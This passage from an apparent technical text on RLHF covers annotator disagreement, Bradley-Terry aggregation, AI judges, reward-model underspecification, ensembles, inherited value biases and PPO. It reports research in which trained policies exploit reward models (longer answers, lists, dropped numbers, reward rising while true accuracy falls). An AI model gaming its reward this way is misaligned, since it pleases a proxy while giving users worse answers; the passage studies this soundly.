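Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on some contractors' preferences could predict those of others. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors in the training groups and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for those in the held-out group. This is good evidence that a reward model learns more than the quirks of particular contractors. But all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same guidelines, so the result is much weaker evidence about people OpenAI would not have hired.

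### How a single score handles two opinions

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and collecting more judgments will average it out. Other disagreement persists because people want different things. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both as noise around a single score. If a share p of annotators prefers A to B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 55% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about +0.20. If 45% prefer A, it is about −0.20. A ten-point change in the share of annotators who prefer A therefore reverses which answer training favours, even though annotators are nearly evenly split in both cases. This can happen without any annotator changing their mind. If 70% of one group and 30% of another prefer A, the overall share falls from 55% to 45% when the first group shrinks from five eighths of the pool to three eighths.

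A reward gap of 0.20 is more than four times InstructGPT's KL penalty for making an answer ten times as likely, so even a slim majority can change what the policy usually does.

With three or more answers, the result can even go against the majority. Take a question about a contested political issue. Answer A takes a side, B sets out both sides, and C declines to answer. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the annotators compare every pair equally often, the scores come out as follows, with A's score set to zero:

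| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: takes a side | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B: sets out both sides | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | +0.31 |
| C: declines | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Six in ten annotators like A best, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B actually wins 40% of the time. If the developer had left refusals out of the answers, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B.

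The reason lies in the condition that the best-fitting scores must satisfy. If pᵢⱼ is the share of annotators who prefer answer i to answer j, then for every answer i:

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

The right-hand side adds up the answer's win rates against all the others. The left-hand side rises with the answer's own score, so the answer with the highest average win rate must also have the highest score. Voting theorists call ranking by average win rate the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved its connection to preference learning in 2023. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, including who made the choice.

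B may be a sensible compromise for an assistant that has to serve everybody, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of annotators put A last. But nobody at the company chose to favour compromise over majority rule. The Borda count followed from the loss function, and B wins only because the developer also showed people an answer that nobody ranked first.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning a model to the average annotator may be undesirable, and that when a text mainly affects a minority group, it might be right to give that group's judgments more weight. They also suggested models that users could condition on particular groups' preferences. Either approach requires the developer to record who made each judgment, and public preference datasets rarely include this information.

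### Training on different people's judgments

It is hard to tell from a finished assistant how much its annotators influenced it. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers with American opinion polls and found that some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, but those opinions could also have come from base training or demonstrations. A better way to measure the annotators' influence is to train the same model on different people's judgments and compare the results.

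In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. According to the study's regressions, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did.

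The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven base models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Training on liberals' ratings improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings. The difference between training on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. For toxicity, women's ratings produced 3.4 points more improvement than men's. In all three pairs, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the larger improvement.

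These effects are modest, especially since Ali and colleagues chose the pairs of groups and qualities where the ratings differed most clearly. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups.

How the team processed the ratings seemed to matter more than who gave them. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no one. Part of the gain from using individual ratings may come from having more data, because a majority vote turns about three ratings into one. The training algorithm made an even larger difference, with DPO reducing toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that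 scores several sampled answers against one another.

Sorting comparisons by what people wanted can have more visible effects than sorting them by who those people were. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on comparisons in which people favoured concise answers shortened responses by 60%. But this kind of training brought a significant improvement in only about 40% of the preference categories, perhaps because the researchers used the same settings for every category.

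In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a more representative group of annotators produces a more representative model. They started from PRISM, a public dataset by Kirk and colleagues (2024) that links people's ratings of chatbot answers to information about the raters. They used sortition, the type of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies, to draw 145 raters who matched US adults on seven characteristics, including religion, education and age. The lottery did not take residence into account, so some of the raters lived outside the United States.

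The team trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in several ways. One version learned only from the 145 panel members. Another learned from everyone, but with each rater weighted by their chance of selection:

loss = (1/k) Σᵢ πᵢ Lᵢ

Here πᵢ is the probability that the lottery picks rater i, Lᵢ is the average loss on that rater's comparisons, and k is the size of the panel. The researchers measured the models against 75 principles that a representative American panel had drawn up for an earlier project. The panel-trained model ranked first under six ways of combining the results. The weighted model also beat the one trained on the unweighted pool, and the differences grew with model size.

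The comparison between weighted and unweighted training is the more convincing part. Averaged over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, training on a panel has exactly the same objective as weighted training. Representativeness alone therefore can't explain why the panel did better. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel for their main experiments, so its lead may be partly due to the particular 145 people, or to the different amount of data they supplied.

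Evidence from another kind of task suggests that individuals matter more than demographics. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) collected 147,297 ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model, to predict how a particular person would rate a text. When the person's other ratings were in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions a little, and adding an arbitrary identification number improved them much more. For people who were not in the training data, the demographic details added almost nothing. Most of the apparent benefit had come from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, which let the model identify them individually.

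This null result concerns ratings of tweets, emails and similar texts, not choices between an assistant's answers. It is also compatible with the group differences that Ali and colleagues found, because a difference too small to predict individual choices well can still change which answer a reward model favours. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer A. Someone who knows which group a person belongs to can predict that person's choice 55% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. But a reward model trained on thousands of choices from the first group will favour A, and one trained on the second will favour B.

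### Three accounts of what annotators are for

Whether 55 to 45 should count as a victory for A depends on why the developer asked people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's own judgment to more cases than the developer has time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that the developer should follow their decision because of whom they represent, as a government might follow a citizens' assembly. Each role calls for a different way of collecting the data:

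| Role of annotators | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | How to treat a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer does | Agreement with the developer's own answers | Usually as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | The majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample | Not by agreement | Keep the proportions |
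| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension because Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and hired people who shared them. An unrepresentative group of contractors is not a defect for that purpose. Coyne classes Anthropic's early work under evidence because the team selected workers for the quality of their thinking and let them apply their own standards.

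Developers can undermine their own data collection by combining practices that serve different purposes. For example, if annotators are supposed to represent the public, removing those who disagree with the company defeats that purpose. Vague instructions cause a related problem. Under InstructGPT's guidelines, contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a contractor could take "harmless" to mean harmless in OpenAI's view, in most people's view, or in their own. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain the low agreement rates in the field. This is plausible, and a developer could test it by giving the same comparisons to two groups with differently worded instructions.

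A company that screens annotators for agreement with its own staff, then says independent people made the judgments, can seem to share the blame for bad results while keeping nearly all the control.

Coyne proposes asking separate questions instead of collecting one general preference. The developer could settle matters of style according to their own taste. Knowledgeable people would judge medical dosages, and a sample of the community would judge what is offensive. A representative panel would decide whether an assistant should take a position in a political controversy. The reward model still has to combine these judgments into one number, however, and somebody must decide how much each one counts. Coyne acknowledges this difficulty, but replies that any single reward already involves such weights, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

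Authority is the hardest of the three roles to put into practice. Coyne compares a panel of annotators to an independent agency, which a government sets up and then leaves alone. A law usually protects such an agency, but a developer can ignore a panel's judgments or end its contract. The panel in the experiment by Sana and colleagues was demographically representative, but nobody had promised to follow its decisions.

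### AI judges and written principles

A developer can also replace the annotators with a language model. The developer shows the model two answers, asks which is better, and trains on its choice as if a person had made it. Coyne reports that early studies found this worked about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and cost much less. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF now skip human comparisons for this reason. For some tasks, the developer can set which answer counts as better by how it words the requests. For example, it asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asks for a goldfish poem without that condition, and records the first as the better answer to the full request.

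For less clear-cut qualities, the judge needs instructions. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the judge model applies a list of principles written by people. These principles replace the annotator guidelines, and choosing a judge model replaces recruiting annotators. The list reflects the developer's preferences, but a principle about avoiding harm still leaves the judge to determine what counts as harm. Its interpretation comes from its training text and, if it is a finished assistant, from the preferences of whoever supplied the comparisons used to train it.

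An AI judge can also hide disagreement. Ali and colleagues cite a study that compared 21 language models with about 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. This could have a large effect on the reward. If people split 55 to 45 over two answers, the fitted reward gap is 0.20 points. If a judge model picks A 99 times out of 100, the gap is ln(99), or about 4.6. The judge's dataset would look far more consistent than one made by people, even though the public would be just as divided. A developer could avoid this by training on estimates of how many people would prefer each answer, but would need human data to check those estimates.

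The three roles apply here too. When a company writes the principles, the judge model extends the company's views. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to represent the public writes them instead, and the 75 principles in the sortition experiment came from such a group. This gives the public a say in the wording, but how the principles apply in each case still depends on how the judge model interprets them.

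*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a way to make some of these choices visible. The method builds the reward from separate scores on a rubric, and the developer can change the weight of each item before using the reward to select answers for further training. One test setting has 2,000 political questions on 25 topics, and a judge model rates each answer from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). Hiring different annotators could change a model's political lean without anyone intending it, whereas a developer with an explicit rubric can change the lean by editing a number, and has to choose a value for that number even if the aim is neutrality.

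## Why equally accurate reward models disagree

The next stage uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. Suppose a team trains two reward models on the same comparisons, with the same settings but different random seeds. The two will usually predict annotators' choices about equally well, but if the team uses each to pick the best of 16 new answers, they will often pick different ones. This happens because many scoring functions fit the training data but score new answers differently, which is called underspecification. Which function the team ends up with depends partly on chance and partly on the base model.

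### Turning a language model into a scorer

As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers (a vector) at each token. Its last layer converts that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next-token probabilities. To build a reward model, developers remove this last layer and attach a much smaller one, the scalar head, which outputs a single number. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the change as replacing a matrix of size d × |V| with one of size d × 1, where d is the length of the vector and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Ignoring details that vary between projects, the score is:

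r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the vector at the end of answer y to prompt x, and w holds the weights of the new head. In Llama 3.1 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers, so the head adds only about 4,000 weights to a network with eight billion. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the head and, in most projects, the rest of the network.

The head starts with no information about anyone's preferences, but the vector h already reflects topic, tone, format, and whatever else helped the base model predict text. A reward model can therefore distinguish answers in these ways from the start, and the comparisons mostly determine how much each distinction should count.

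### What the comparisons leave open

Because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between scores, these two reward models fit the comparisons equally well for any function C that depends on the prompt alone:

r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x)

If one model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them −4 and −6, both predict that the first answer wins 88% of the time. The constant difference between the models' scores does little harm when a developer trains a policy with only one of them, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. It causes trouble when a developer combines several models. Here, a cautious developer who took the lower of the two scores for each answer would always use the second model's, so the first would have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small penalty to the loss,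 0.01 × (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))², which pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

A more serious gap concerns answers unlike the ones that annotators compared. Suppose that in every comparison the more detailed answer is also the longer one. A reward model that scores detail and one that scores length will make the same predictions, both on the training data and on held-out comparisons from the same source. They will disagree as soon as a policy produces a long answer with no detail in it. In terms of the formula above, keep h fixed and let v be a direction in which no two compared answers differ:

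v · (h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)) = 0 for every pair in the data

Then the weights w and w + v have exactly the same loss. How much of v ends up in the head depends on its initial weights and on any settings that favour small weights. Real datasets rarely have no examples that differ along a given direction, but for many directions they have only a handful, so a few careless judgments can determine the head's weight along them.

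*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen network, Google's Gemma-2B-IT, and learned from the same comparisons, so only their heads differed. On each of four benchmark sets, the variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. That corresponds to a typical spread of about two points, enough to turn a 50% preference into an 88% preference. Because these are raw scores, the variance may exaggerate the disagreement. Some of it could come from each model adding its own constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt, which doesn't change their ranking.

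### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, measured disagreement in the rankings themselves. They also separated the effect of the seed for base training from that of the seed for fine-tuning on comparisons. This required repeating the base training, which researchers can rarely afford, so they used T5, a family of fairly small language models. They trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

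In the first of three tasks, the reward models learned from human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In the second, they learned from half of a set of helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. In the third, they learned from labels for whether a summary is consistent with its source article, rather than from preferences between pairs.

On held-out data, the 25 models were almost interchangeable. The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of several sampled answers, a procedure known as best-of-n, and counted how often two models chose the same one. For helpfulness, the results were:

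| Size of reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Same choice from 16 answers, different base-training seeds | Same choice from 16 answers, same base-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 41% | 62% |
| 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 41% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 44% | 55% |

Two reward models whose base models were trained with different random seeds chose different answers more than half the time, at every size, on both helpfulness and Reddit summaries. Even two reward models built on the same base model disagreed on 38% to 45% of helpfulness prompts. Models that shared a base model agreed less as their size increased.

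These figures look worse than they are in one respect. Two models picking at random would agree only 6% of the time, and the top few of 16 answers may be so close in quality that the choice between them hardly matters. By its own scores, a 3-billion-parameter helpfulness model gained 1.51 points by choosing the best of 16 answers instead of a random one. The same choices gained 89% as much when scored by models with the same base-training seed, and about 81% as much (1.23 points) when scored by models with different ones. Most of the improvement therefore remains when other models score the answers, but about a fifth of it disappears when the base-training seed differs. The share that isn't real may be larger, since all of these models learned from the same comparisons and could share mistakes.

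Reinforcement learning makes the disagreement worse. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average correlation between rankings fell during training, and fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak. It was also clearly lower for pairs with different base-training seeds. Training moves the policy away from the kinds of answers that annotators compared and towards answers that one particular reward model scores highly. The growing disagreement doesn't show up in held-out accuracy because held-out comparisons contain the old kinds of answers.

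T5 is old and small by current standards, but newer work has also found stable averages and unstable details. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports how a reward model trained with five different seeds scored on RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for reward models. The overall score varied by only about 0.011, while the score on a subset that depends on subtle distinctions varied by 0.072. When only the hardware differed, the subset score varied by 0.008, so nearly all of the instability came from the seed.

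### Why averaging reward models helps only partly

If each reward model makes different mistakes, an obvious remedy is to train several and combine their scores, which researchers call an ensemble. Suppose that k models have errors of equal variance s², and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is:

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If five reward models have uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0), their average has a fifth of the error variance of a single model. At ρ = 0.8, the average still has 84% of a single model's error variance. Adding more models cannot bring this below 80%, because averaging an ensemble removes only the errors that its members don't share.

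Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members had different base-training seeds. In the other, they shared a base model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The researchers combined the members' scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The results differed little between these methods, and the mean usually did as well as any. They used a larger reward model, trained on the same data, to judge the results. When the largest reward models were used to choose the best of 64 summaries, a single reward model's choices beat the supervised model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble that shared a base model and 90.0% for the one that did not.

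The benefit was much larger when reinforcement learning optimised harder against a weak reward model. For helpfulness, with the smallest reward models and a fairly weak KL penalty, policies trained against a single reward model got an average score of −0.35 from the judge. Policies trained against an ensemble averaged 0.04 when its members shared a base model, and 1.22 when their base models were trained from different seeds. With a penalty four times as strong, all three scored between 1.4 and 1.5. An ensemble and a KL penalty both protect against over-optimisation, so each matters most when the other is weak or absent.

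*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains part of this. It proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, improvements on its score carry over to the true reward, and that averaging several reward models brings the score closer to the true reward. But the proof measures closeness under the base model's own distribution of answers, so answers that the base model almost never gives count for very little. A strongly trained policy may drift towards those answers.

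Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that policies picked up whichever reward model was used to train them, and the ensembles did nothing to prevent these habits. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to around 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of answers in the annotators' data were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred both traits, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. When the researchers trained for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer that can be wrong.

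Ensembles detect uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, where small differences between members change the outcome. Far from the training data, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence. The automatic judge may have missed the same errors. The researchers found more over-optimisation when they switched to a different language model as judge, one that had not seen the comparisons.

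Choosing ensemble members from different model families does not guarantee a fix either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different developers judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were right, and the reward was their average verdict. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the reward was somewhat easier to exploit than one from four independent reward models would be.

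### What reward models inherit from their base models

Random seeds make reward models disagree in no particular direction, but the choice of base model can push them in a consistent one. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which examined ten of the leading open reward models. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on a version of Meta's Llama 3.

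In this test, the researchers take a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and record the reward for every candidate word. An earlier study used this method on two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

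To test whether this was an isolated result, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary in which psychologists sorted words into two broad groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love", "friends" and "family". The team wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the "best" questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst" questions, as it should if it reflects something like a value and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized by the usual convention (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

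The contrast is only relative, though, because the Llama-based models also favoured communion among their highest-scoring words. Their top ten had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

The pattern was already there before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at how probable Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B considered the same words as answers, and found the same split, both in the chat versions and in the base models. They also combined the two models' probabilities into a single score for each token. If p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the score is:

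½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The first factor excludes words that neither model would ever produce, and the second is positive for words that Llama favours. Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models tested, and the gap was generally larger for larger models.

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point, so the team also trained its own from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed for roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. The models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based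 one raising its scores for communion words such as "families". In a second series of runs, on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different source, the gap shrank as the amount of data increased. About 100,000 comparisons were needed to largely offset the difference between the two starting points.

That is a lot of comparisons, but InstructGPT's contractors produced at least twice as many. Two further results, however, suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more strongly than those built on Gemma. Their distance from the other two did not shrink during training, and it persisted at the largest amount of data. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between two public reward models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, that had each learned from more than 630,000 comparisons. Those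 models were trained with a method that keeps the original next-token layer and includes a penalty designed to preserve the model's ability to generate text. The penalty may well preserve the model's leanings too, so this case is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

Most preference data consist of whole paragraphs, so one-word answers are unusual to score, and a leaning that appears for a bare "Freedom" could have little effect on a full reply about, say, whether to move abroad for a job. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but point to earlier work in which searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens gave similar results. They tested only a few model families and a few kinds of values, and their controlled runs used fixed seeds, so the runs don't measure how much the gap would vary by chance. Still, the same contrast appeared in the public models, the controlled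 runs and the base models' probabilities, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also fits the account of underspecification above. Comparisons between ordinary answers contain very little evidence about the merits of "Love" and "Freedom", so the reward model keeps much of the leaning it started with.

### The starting point also shows in the trained policy

The policy's starting point can influence the finished assistant, as can the reward model's. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked the policy through training with a test borrowed from psychology. In the test, a speaker privately gives a cake that someone has baked between one and five stars. The model must choose what the speaker would say about the cake from eight options (four descriptions and their negations).

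The researchers fitted the choices to a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It assumes that a speaker picks an utterance u according to a weighted sum of three goals:

U(u) = ω₁ · informing + ω₂ · pleasing + ω₃ · appearing

The first goal is to convey the true opinion, the second is to make the listener feel good, and the third is to appear to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights ω form a profile that the researchers can track during training.

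They trained eight policies, one for each combination of two starting models (chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The profiles changed most in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, UltraFeedback, whose AI-generated judgments emphasise instruction-following and truthfulness, raised the weight on informing, while Anthropic's human comparisons tended to raise the weight on pleasing. But the two starting models did not converge. With either dataset and either algorithm, the Qwen policies put more weight on informing and less on appearances than the Llama policies did.

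All four PPO runs used the same reward model, so the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama must have come from the policies. Each run made only one pass through the preference data, though, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. Both starting models had also been through their developers' own assistant training, so Murthy and colleagues can't separate the influence of the base model from that of the earlier demonstrations and comparisons. The results still show that training two models on the same preference data can leave them behaving differently.

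### How rewording changes the ranking

A single reward model can also reverse its ranking of two answers when someone rewrites them without changing which is better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) formally defines a reward model as unstable on a pair of answers if some edit preserves their content and people's preference between them but reverses the order of the model's scores.

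Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested for this systematically. They started with RewardBench, an older benchmark of answer pairs on which the best reward models exceed 95% accuracy, and altered the pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or appending "and true is true" five times.

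In all of the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solution happened to put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect one put it under a heading that said "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of one reward model fell from above 95% to 73%. Evidently the box had been raising its scores substantially. Some of the more adversarial edits pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The reward model that ranked first of seven on the original benchmark lost that place under 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who picks the top reward model on a leaderboard may be choosing the one best suited to the leaderboard's formatting.

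In a reward model that the team trained in the standard way, ordinary paraphrases reduced accuracy on simple chat questions by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 16 for the other changes. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and a few may have changed the meaning.

The researchers then trained a reward model with an added penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores:

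loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + 10 · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is a human rating of the answer, and ỹ is the paraphrase. The dataset had ratings, so the Bradley-Terry loss wasn't needed. The average drop on chat questions fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, and the improvement extended to kinds of edits that were not used in training. Accuracy on the original chat questions fell by about 3 points. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to select or train on answers, a language-model judge preferred the results of the more stable one in up to 59% of cases. On reasoning questions, the drop was still almost 16 points after the extra training.

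### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

Accuracy can mislead in yet another way, because it takes account only of which answer scores higher and ignores by how much. Imagine two reward models that both rank a good answer above a bad one. The first scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and the second 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate on this pair, but the second gives the policy a much stronger push towards the good answer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out the consequences. The quantity that matters is the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers:

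Var = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3). If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower limit on training time rises by a factor of ten. This applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can therefore be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

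To test this, the researchers needed to know the true reward, so they used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judgment. They used it to label comparisons between answers, then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale. The table shows ArmoRM and some of these reward models.

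| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team then used each one for reinforcement learning on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Training with the squeezed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward considerably more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM was itself the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy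 on the policy's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models, one of which the team had designed to make the point, so the exact values don't mean much.

Accuracy still matters. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is over-optimisation. The effect of scores being close together also depends partly on the settings, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the objective as dividing the KL penalty by ten. For best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

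The table also shows how a benchmark can favour the wrong reward model. Of the three ordinary reward models listed, the one trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate on answers like those, which are what a public benchmark contains, but the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy improved policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

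Which reward model works best also depends on the policy. The researchers tried four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91, on several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. None produced the largest improvement for every policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and almost identical scores to another's. An outside team that used a company's exact reward model but started from a different policy could therefore get a noticeably different assistant.

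## How reinforcement learning amplifies the reward model's preferences

Reinforcement learning turns differences in score into differences in how often the policy gives each answer. A reward model might score one answer slightly above another because 55% of annotators preferred it, or because of the reward model's random seed. Depending on the training settings, the policy may favour that answer slightly or give it nearly every time.

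### One step of PPO

A PPO run repeats the same cycle many times. The training program draws a batch of prompts, samples an answer to each from the current policy, and records the probability that the policy gave to every token. The reward model then gives each finished answer a score, r(x, y). Next, the program subtracts the KL penalty, which for a single sampled answer is the second term here:

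R = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

If an answer scores 1.5 and its penalty is 0.05, R is 1.45. Programs usually subtract the penalty token by token but add the score only at the end of the answer.

Whether 1.45 is a good result depends on the prompt. Some requests earn high scores whatever the policy writes, and others earn low ones. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each token. The advantage is the difference between the actual reward and this prediction:

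Aₜ = (reward from token t onwards) − V(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if the value model predicted 1.2, which gives an advantage of +0.25, and less likely if it predicted 1.6, which gives an advantage of −0.15. Because this estimate is noisy, most programs blend it with others that cover only the next few tokens. GRPO compares several sampled answers instead of using a value model.

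The last part of the step changes the weights. For each token, let ρₜ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the program sampled it. PPO maximises the average of:

min(ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range. A common choice for ε is 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising it to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further does not. With a negative advantage, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 8%. After a few updates on the batch, the program discards the answers and samples new ones from the changed policy.

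Clipping slows changes to the policy but doesn't limit how large they can become over many updates. For example, thirteen consecutive increases of 20% make a token more than ten times as likely. Only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against thinking of RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss. The policy generates its own training text, so each update also changes the text it learns from next.

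### The ideal solution

PPO searches for a policy with a high average reward after the KL penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

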